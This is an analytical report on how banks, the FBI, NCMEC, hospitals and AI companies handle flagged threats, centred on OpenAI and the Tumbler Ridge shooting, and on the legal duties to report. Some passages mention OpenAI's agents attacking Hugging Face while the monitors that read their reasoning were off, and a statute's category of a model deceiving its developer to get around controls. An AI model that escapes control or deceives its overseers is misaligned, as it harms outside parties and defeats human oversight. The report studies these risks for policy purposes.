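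### A bank's staff and an FBI tip line

Banks run software that flags suspicious transactions for staff to investigate and, if necessary, report to the government. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to breaking US money laundering laws and agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

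Much of the failure at TD Bank was in detection, although the bank is often cited as an example of warnings that nobody acted on. Its software did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, so most of the activity could never have raised an alert.

The bank's employees noticed anyway. When one asked how a customer's purchase of more than $1 million in bank cheques in a day was not money laundering, a colleague answered, "oh it 100% is". The customer's network had given employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its deposits. Prosecutors also blamed the bank's executives, who had refused to let compliance spending grow from year to year. Because the staff in that exchange already recognised the danger, they needed managers who were willing to lose the customer, not a better alert.

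The Parkland case is closer to the Tumbler Ridge one. On 14 February 2018 a 19-year-old former student, Nikolas Cruz, killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Almost six weeks earlier, a woman close to Cruz had called the FBI's national tip line. She said he owned guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The call taker found an earlier tip about a YouTube comment in which someone using Cruz's name planned to become a "professional school shooter". After talking to a supervisor, the call taker closed the case without sending it to the FBI's Miami office.

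Two days after the shooting, the FBI admitted that it had broken its own procedures, which required it to treat the call as a potential threat to life. The government later agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle claims by victims and their families.

This was a better warning than OpenAI could have given about Jesse Van Rootselaar. It came from someone who knew Cruz, and it included his name, his guns and the type of target. The FBI had even connected it to the earlier tip, which OpenAI apparently failed to do with the warnings about Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend. It is unknown whether a visit from the Miami office would have stopped Cruz, but a referral does not guarantee that the police will act. An AI company that stops worrying about a user once it has called the police is relying on a second organisation that also has reviewers, supervisors and a backlog.

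### Whether alerts make people less careful

To show that an alert system reduces other precautions, a researcher has to compare people who have one with people who don't. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made this comparison in 1999 using a simulated flying task. Some participants had only the gauges to watch, while others also had a computer that alerted them to most problems. Participants with the computer caught 59% of the problems it missed, compared with 97% of the same problems for participants without it.

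Those participants were students with nothing at stake, but some evidence comes from professionals too. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a large study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The 107 American radiologists who had worked both with and without the software caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two sets of scans may have differed in other ways.

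This supports the claim for individuals who watch a screen. It is much weaker evidence about companies, where the precaution at risk might be a safer test environment or a decision not to release a model. There is no comparable study of an AI company, and the Hugging Face attack is a poor example of the effect. OpenAI's software for reading its agents' reasoning wasn't running at the time, so the company can hardly have relaxed its precautions because it trusted that software.

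The effect is still plausible at AI companies. A team that expects a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent has less reason to spend a week making the sandbox harder to escape. This would be hard to see from outside, because the choice looks like ordinary prioritising if nobody records it.

### Whether outsiders are reassured

Companies present detection as a reason to trust them. NCMEC told the Senate that many companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Meta says its total, the highest of any company, reflects its "commitment and investment". OpenAI presents its 200 referrals in one quarter in a similar way.

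It is less clear that anyone believes them. Journalists became more worried when they misread the 2025 figures for AI-related reports. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that they took the figures as a count of AI-generated abuse images, though nearly 80% of the reports in the first half of the year involved none. The Senate opened an inquiry into eight companies in response to NCMEC's findings. US authorities had reason to doubt TD Bank's monitoring long before its guilty plea, because they had fined it $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity.

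These examples can't rule out that some outsiders are reassured, because people who are reassured don't open inquiries. To measure the effect, researchers would have to tell some people only how much a company detects, tell others both how much it detects and how often it acts, and compare how much each group trusts it. The report counts show only that people can easily misread a total with no breakdown, in either direction.

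The evidence is better for false assurance inside organisations. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that hospital administrators counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to change what happened to the patient. An AI company's leaders could make the administrators' mistake if they see their monitors' detection rates every month but never learn what happened to the flags.

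### Ranking alerts and forcing a response

The remedy with the clearest results is to show people fewer alerts and make the serious ones stand out. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One hospital ranked its alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most serious alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%.

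The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the first hospital did not let doctors override those alerts. But doctors also paid more attention to the alerts they could override. Because of the ranking, they seem to have thought an alert was worth reading.

Blocking an action can do harm. In a 2010 randomised trial, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe a particular antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors who got the alert dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for doctors who did not. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. AI companies therefore have reason to be careful about acting automatically against users.

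Making alerts too discreet doesn't work either. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't. The researchers recommended repeating the interruptions less often rather than switching them off.

In child protection, ranking reports by urgency depends on honest labeling. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025, or one in 400. Platforms can also mark a report as high priority, and officers told Grossman and colleagues that they stop all other work to handle one. The officers complained that some platforms overuse the label, perhaps to shift the blame to the police if a child comes to harm. AI companies would soon create the same problem if they described the danger in every referral as imminent.

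Routing also needs checking. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC created a category for less serious reports, which were not supposed to go directly to the task forces. Meta says it discovered only the following January that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. Fixing the error cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse images by around 45%.

Filtering can also remove important reports. NCMEC found that Meta had failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions. Meta says NCMEC had asked it to limit such reports to the most urgent cases. Both may be right, since a stricter filter will miss some children who need help.

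### Deadlines, owners and second readers

US banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after they detect it. The deadline did little good at TD because it never started for transactions that the software did not monitor. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for agents has the same weakness, since the 30 minutes start only when a monitor raises an alert. A deadline can keep a known case from sitting in a queue, but the TD case gives no reason to expect it to do more.

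Banks must also name a person who is responsible for their controls on money laundering. TD had such people, but prosecutors said its executives would not let their budget grow. Naming someone makes it easier to assign blame afterwards, but that person needs money and authority to prevent anything. NCMEC had a similar experience with xAI. In 2025 it met xAI's staff about the company's poor reports, and eventually had to take the matter to X Corp., a related company. After X Corp. intervened, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with much more information about the users.

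Amazon's experience is the best argument for a second reader. Human review reduced a million reports to 4,376, and according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), the company now checks material from the public web before reporting it. Reviewers can check this material reliably because they can see what an image shows.

A second reader also adds little if they only hear the first reader's summary. The FBI's call taker consulted a supervisor about Cruz, and the case was closed anyway. A reviewer who reads the original material before hearing a colleague's opinion is more likely to catch a mistake. Some platforms limit second readings because looking at abuse images harms staff.

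### Checking dismissed alerts

Hospitals can use a simple audit to check whether their staff dismiss the right alerts. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes an audit of 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. A researcher collected details from each patient's record, an experienced doctor reviewed every case, and a third person settled disagreements. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly.

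AI companies could do the same with dismissed flags, but a small random sample would tell them little about rare dangers. Suppose that auditors read 300 dismissed flags and find no dangerous user. If 1% of all the dismissed flags were dangerous, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditors could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were dangerous. But a company that had dismissed 10,000 flags might still have missed almost 100 dangerous people. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the auditors would need a sample of about 30,000.

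They would do better to choose cases where a mistake is more likely. The kidney study took 200 of its 300 warnings from the doctors who overrode them most often. An AI company could start with users its reviewers cleared more than once, bans it reversed on appeal, and cases where staff disagreed. An audit of that last group would have included Van Rootselaar's account months before the attack.

### Telling the sender what happened

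Feedback might be an easy way to improve reports, but the police rarely give any. NCMEC has built a form for officers to record what became of each report, but few fill it in, probably because they are too busy. One small platform told Grossman and colleagues that it had never heard back about any of its reports. A larger one complained that without feedback it was safer to hand over anything than to think about how to report well.

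Blunt feedback seems to work better than polite feedback. One company had been reporting many files that its AI tool had misclassified as abuse. NCMEC emailed about it so kindly that the company didn't grasp how serious the problem was. The company investigated only when NCMEC warned that it would name the company publicly.

The Senate inquiry applied the same pressure on a larger scale. In April 2026 its chairman, Chuck Grassley, wrote to eight companies about NCMEC's complaints, and by August NCMEC reported that all eight had improved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* lists promises such as better location data and fewer duplicates. The inquiry doesn't explain all of the improvement, because NCMEC had seen progress at Meta and xAI before it began. No one has published whether the better reports led to more arrests or rescues of children.

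Under the US constitution, if the police or NCMEC tell a company what to search for, a court may treat the company as an agent of the government and throw out evidence it found without a warrant. AI companies would face much the same risk if they asked the police which conversations to look for. It should be safer for officers to tell OpenAI afterwards that a person it reported turned out to be harmless, although the companies' lawyers may still be nervous about that.

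### Where AI companies differ

An abuse image is usually illegal in itself, but a violent message may be fiction or an outburst. Once NCMEC's analysts have looked at an image and identified it, software can recognise later copies. This does not work for threats, because people phrase them differently each time. AI companies will therefore find it harder than NCMEC does to rank their flags, and should expect less from automation.

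Doctors who override an alert often have better information than the software, because they know their patients and can examine them. Reviewers at AI companies lack this advantage, and usually see the same text that the classifier scored, with more of the conversation around it. High override rates in hospitals are therefore a poor guide to how often a safety reviewer should disagree with a classifier.

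The volumes also differ. OpenAI made slightly more than two referrals a day in the summer of 2026, while NCMEC received about 58,000 reports a day in 2025. OpenAI's referrals are too few to overwhelm the police, so it has little excuse for sending ones that lack detail. An investigator could spend hours on each and telephone the officers who received it. That would become impossible if other companies made referrals too and the total came close to the number of abuse reports.

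The older examples apply least to AI agents. A company monitoring its own software faces almost none of the obstacles that Grossman and colleagues found between platforms and police. The hospital evidence on volume and repetition still applies, because people have to read alerts about agents too. But with the planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues propose, a company can test changes to these alerts within days, without putting a patient or a child at risk.

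## Who the law obliges to act on a flag

US banks must report suspicious transactions, and platforms must report child abuse images they become aware of. No federal statute requires a chatbot company to report a threat of violence that it reads. Whether OpenAI had to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar therefore depends mostly on negligence law. American judges have developed that law case by case, and it rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger.

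### The general rule and Tarasoff

People generally have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that American courts often follow, states that realising someone needs protection does not by itself create a duty to protect them. For example, if a man overhears a stranger in a bar planning a robbery and does nothing, the victim can't sue him.

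People can have a legal duty to act if their conduct helped create the danger, or if they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner. The best-known extension of this idea came from a court case over a killing in California.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from abroad. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

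In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court let the parents of the victim, Tarasoff, pursue their claim against the therapists, even though one therapist had called the police. It rejected the claim against the campus police officers because they had no special relationship with Tarasoff or with the patient, Poddar.

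California has since narrowed the duty. A therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Courts can be strict about who is identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a teenager who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The state's supreme court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because he had threatened no particular child.

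### What the families and OpenAI argue

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that OpenAI became responsible because it knew of the danger. One of the April lawsuits alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", Bond reports. The September complaints allege that OpenAI knew an attack was coming and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). OpenAI can't easily claim that it didn't know about conversations its staff read and banned the account over, although the name of a classifier category doesn't prove that anyone at the company believed there was a plan.

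OpenAI first filed dozens of motions to have the cases moved to British Columbia, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It later filed a motion challenging the claims themselves, and an unredacted version became public some weeks afterward, on 7 December. In that motion, the company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

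OpenAI makes the same argument about the Florida State University shooting, and adds that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If OpenAI is right about duty, the difference between the two cases hardly matters, because a company that noticed the warning signs would owe the victims no more than one that missed them.

The comparison with a therapist is weak in some ways. A therapist has training, meets the patient and can ask questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had a transcript from one of hundreds of millions of users. But people confide in ChatGPT much as they do in a therapist, and OpenAI can read what they write and cut off their access. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the plaintiffs would need an identifiable victim. They allege that the investigators found a threat against real people, but if the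 June conversations named no person or school, *Thompson* would be a serious obstacle, since even a therapist who had heard the same things might have had no duty to warn anyone.

The plaintiffs have a stronger case if they can prove that ChatGPT helped with the attack, because the general rule doesn't protect those who add to a danger. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI replies that they quote her conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that after a series of safer answers, she complained about the newer versions and said she would switch to another company's AI, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

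These figures are relevant to whether ChatGPT encouraged her, but 1,800 refusals don't excuse a harmful answer to the next request. They are also relevant to what OpenAI knew. Its software detected a problem in her requests 1,800 times, but it is unclear from the published accounts of the motion whether any of those refusals also produced a flag for a person to read. Courts will have to decide whether a company knows something that only its software has detected.

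Precedent also gives OpenAI some support. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a social website owed no duty to a user who died from drugs he had found through it, even though the site had recommended groups to him and notified him of replies. But other users had written those replies, whereas ChatGPT wrote its own.

OpenAI therefore has a fairly strong argument about its June 2025 decision alone, and a weaker one about what ChatGPT allegedly wrote. British Columbia's attorney general has condemned the company's "documented failure to notify law enforcement" (Government of British Columbia). OpenAI admits it didn't notify anyone, but nobody has yet established that the law required it to. If the cases move to British Columbia, the courts there could consider *Tarasoff* but would not have to follow it.

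### Whether liability would discourage looking

If companies are liable only for dangers they know about, they can reduce their liability by knowing less. Suppose ten users of a chatbot will attack someone this year, and reasonable monitoring would flag six of them, but reviewers would refer only five of those and wrongly dismiss the sixth. A company that monitors could be sued over the user it dismissed, while one that doesn't monitor would know about none of the ten and face no such lawsuit, despite doing far less to protect anyone.

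Online services once faced a similar problem. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material it hadn't reviewed. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so that moderating would no longer be a legal risk.

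A court could avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable company should have known. *Tarasoff* used this standard for therapists. In the example, the company that looked away could then be sued over all six attackers it would have found. But courts would have to decide how much of people's private conversations a reasonable company reads, and companies might respond by reading nearly all of them.

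The published evidence suggests that OpenAI has not reduced its monitoring of users. It made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter after the first lawsuits, though it also had other reasons to, including public anger and pressure from Canada's government. Companies might instead become more careful about what they write down, because a dozen employees arguing over a user leave a record that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand. An executive who wanted to reduce that risk could keep the classifiers but discourage the arguments. That would be a bad outcome, because disagreement among reviewers is useful evidence that a case needs a closer look.

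A duty to warn can also do harm by changing how the people it covers behave. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they adopted such duties for therapists, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. Edwards suggested that dangerous patients might avoid treatment, or therapists might avoid dangerous patients. States that adopted a duty may have differed in other ways, so this study alone can't establish that the duties caused the increase. But a chatbot user who fears being reported can switch to another company within a minute, as Van Rootselaar said she would for a different reason.

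### Permission to call the police

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally bars companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. But a provider may disclose communications relating to an emergency to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure without delay, according to the text on FindLaw.

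The section uses the word "may", as does the official 2010 edition (GovInfo, 2010). A company that qualifies for the exception can call the police without breaking this law, but it doesn't have to. A provider can qualify even if it was wrong about a coming attack, as long as its belief was honest. However, it must have believed that the danger required disclosure without delay. If OpenAI had thought in June 2025 only that Van Rootselaar might attack someone eventually, it would have struggled to argue that the danger was that urgent.

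The exception also fits a Canadian case badly, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local agency, which doesn't include the RCMP. A cautious company would send a warning about a Canadian user to the FBI and let it contact the Canadian police, much as OpenAI did with the farmer in Brazil. OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, but these may need another legal basis, such as the separate exception for user consent.

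All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. For more than twenty years, courts have treated what people send to a website as electronic communications, even though a computer rather than a person receives it. They have also treated search queries as the contents of those communications, and a chatbot prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query. Pfefferkorn also points to a Homeland Security warrant for ChatGPT data that cited the Act, but concedes that the federal agent may have copied the wording from a template.

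On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases in federal court, rejected OpenAI's attempt to use the Act to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny, she also found that the company had not shown that it couldn't consent to disclosure itself. OpenAI had also cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but no Canadian authority had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley allowed redactions for instructions on making weapons and for references to other people, and left the complete logs for a later decision.

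Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to make its case in a dispute about sealing documents. The ruling leaves open whether the Act can cover a chatbot, and another judge could reach a different conclusion given better arguments.

Still, the ruling matters for the question of duty, because if the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can argue that a state court must not punish it for keeping quiet about a danger that federal law didn't let it disclose. Otherwise, OpenAI loses that defence and its choice in June looks more voluntary. Everyone else would also have weaker privacy, because the Act limits when the police can demand people's chats.

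In 2024 a California appeal court held that the Act did not protect material that Snap and Meta could access for their own business purposes. That reasoning could easily extend to a company that scans conversations for danger. The state's supreme court took up the case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists it as pending.

### Canada's bill

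Canada's government considered a tougher approach soon after the shooting. According to *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* (Geist, 2026), there were reports by March that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, might press companies to tell the police about more private chats. The Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which followed in June, regulates chatbots but is much milder about reporting chats to the police.

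The main rule for dangerous users in the bill before the Parliament of Canada, section 51, concerns the chatbot's reply. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. The operator must also let users flag a chatbot's failure to do this and give them a person to contact. None of the chatbot duties in sections 48 to 57 requires a call to the police.

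Instead, companies would have to disclose what they do. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that operators would have to publish a digital safety plan describing any protocols for escalating serious risks to law enforcement, and how often they notify the police. The equivalent section for social media refers to the operator's criteria and processes "if any", so a company without a process could apparently comply by admitting to having none. The operator would also have to name the agencies it notified and describe the circumstances, but the public version would omit the circumstances.

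These disclosures would have been useful before Tumbler Ridge, when outsiders didn't know OpenAI's threshold or how few referrals it made. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to refer the case. It might have required ChatGPT to offer Van Rootselaar a crisis line, though ChatGPT may already have done so, given the 500 recommendations that OpenAI counts.

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). Others worry that it goes too far. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a "crisis service" could include the RCMP. That reading seems strained, because giving a user a number to call is very different from sending their messages to the police. The Canadian Civil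 Liberties Association has a more plausible concern, that platforms could suppress lawful expression because they fear fines (Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026)). The same fear could lead a company to report too many people.

The bill is not law. A House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). The responsible minister, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill there (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). He is open to changing it, so a reporting duty could still be added.

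### Laws that would require a report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, under Article 18, to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as past ones. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information provided by users at their request. Saved conversations arguably fit that definition, but the law's drafters had websites and social media in mind.

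In the US, Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn proposed something similar in 2020 and again in 2021. Their See Something, Say Something Online Act, modelled on banks' reports of suspicious transactions, never passed. US states have so far been more willing to regulate chatbots' replies than to require such reports. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referral to a crisis service, but need not include referral to the police.

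| Measure | Threshold for a report | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Police or courts in the EU country concerned | Promptly | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force, but may not cover chatbots |
| See Something, Say Something Online Act | A suspicious message about a major crime that the company knew or should have known about | US Justice Department | 30 days, with an immediate phone call to police if urgent | Loss of Section 230 protection | Never passed |
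| Bill C-34 | None: the company discloses its own criteria | The new regulator receives the safety plan | No deadline for telling police | Fines | In committee |

Under the American bill, a company's safest choice would have been to report almost anything, because the bill covered messages the company should have known about and threatened its most valuable legal protection. The bill's 30-day deadline would also have been useless for most threats.

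### A narrower duty

Legislators could avoid much of this with a duty modelled on the one for therapists. Cheon and colleagues' eight criteria are for deciding when a company may refer a user, not when it must, but several of them would work as limits on a duty. A company would have to report only serious threats to life or physical safety, and only after a person had reviewed them. It would send the police only the relevant messages, and a separate rule would restrict prosecutors' use of those messages to punish the user.

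It would be a mistake to copy California's requirement of an identifiable victim exactly.

 

A threat to a named school should trigger the duty even if the user doesn't name a pupil, because a duty limited to named victims would miss most planned mass shootings. Cheon and colleagues accept a place or a group as a target for this reason. The duty would also need a short deadline, perhaps 24 hours from the reviewer's decision, and protection from lawsuits for a company that decides carefully but turns out to be wrong. Without that protection, companies would report every borderline case.

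Such a duty would still leave companies free not to look for danger. Legislators could require them to publish how many flags human reviewers read, which would at least expose a company that stopped reading them. Requiring companies to search would be riskier, because American courts might then treat them as acting for the police.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns that putting reporting first raises privacy and constitutional concerns in Canada and neglects how companies design their chatbots. It recommends risk assessments, published safety plans and an independent regulator. These measures might prevent more harm overall, but they wouldn't help a reviewer decide whether to report an alarming conversation.

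### Reporting incidents involving AI systems

Lawmakers have gone further with dangers from the models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with the EU law.

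| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

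SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

These deadlines are much firmer than anything that applies to threats by users, but the definitions of a reportable incident leave large gaps. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report them under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That part applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, but the EU's rules mostly concern models on the market,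 and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

None of these rules would have required a report about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, even if all of them had been in force, because her case involved a person planning or imagining violence rather than a model out of control. The EU's rules could apply after a death in which a model was involved, but a report at that point could only help prevent later deaths.

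### An employee who loses the argument

Suppose an investigator in San Francisco believes that a user will attack a school in a small town, recommends a referral, and is overruled. SB 53 would probably not protect the investigator, though it protects some employees who take safety concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

The law covers employees responsible for critical safety incidents, which may exclude someone whose job is investigating violent users. The employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and wounded 27, so it would fall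 short even if every wound had been serious. The incident must also involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control, so a shooting by a person doesn't qualify, however many people are in danger.

California's general whistleblower law is broader, but it protects a report only if the employee suspects a violation of the law. If OpenAI had no legal duty to call the police, it did not violate the law by deciding not to. The employee could argue that the user was breaking the law, but writing about violence to a chatbot is often not a crime. An employee who took the conversations to the police without permission might also face claims for breach of confidentiality.

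An investigator in New York would have a better chance of protection. The state's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees who disclose an employer's practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. But a court would have to accept that declining to refer a dangerous user is such a practice. The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection.

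The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025, comes closest to covering the case. It would protect employees who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that the use of AI may pose to public safety, and it would not require 50 victims. The company could still refuse to make the call, leaving the investigator to decide whether to make it alone.
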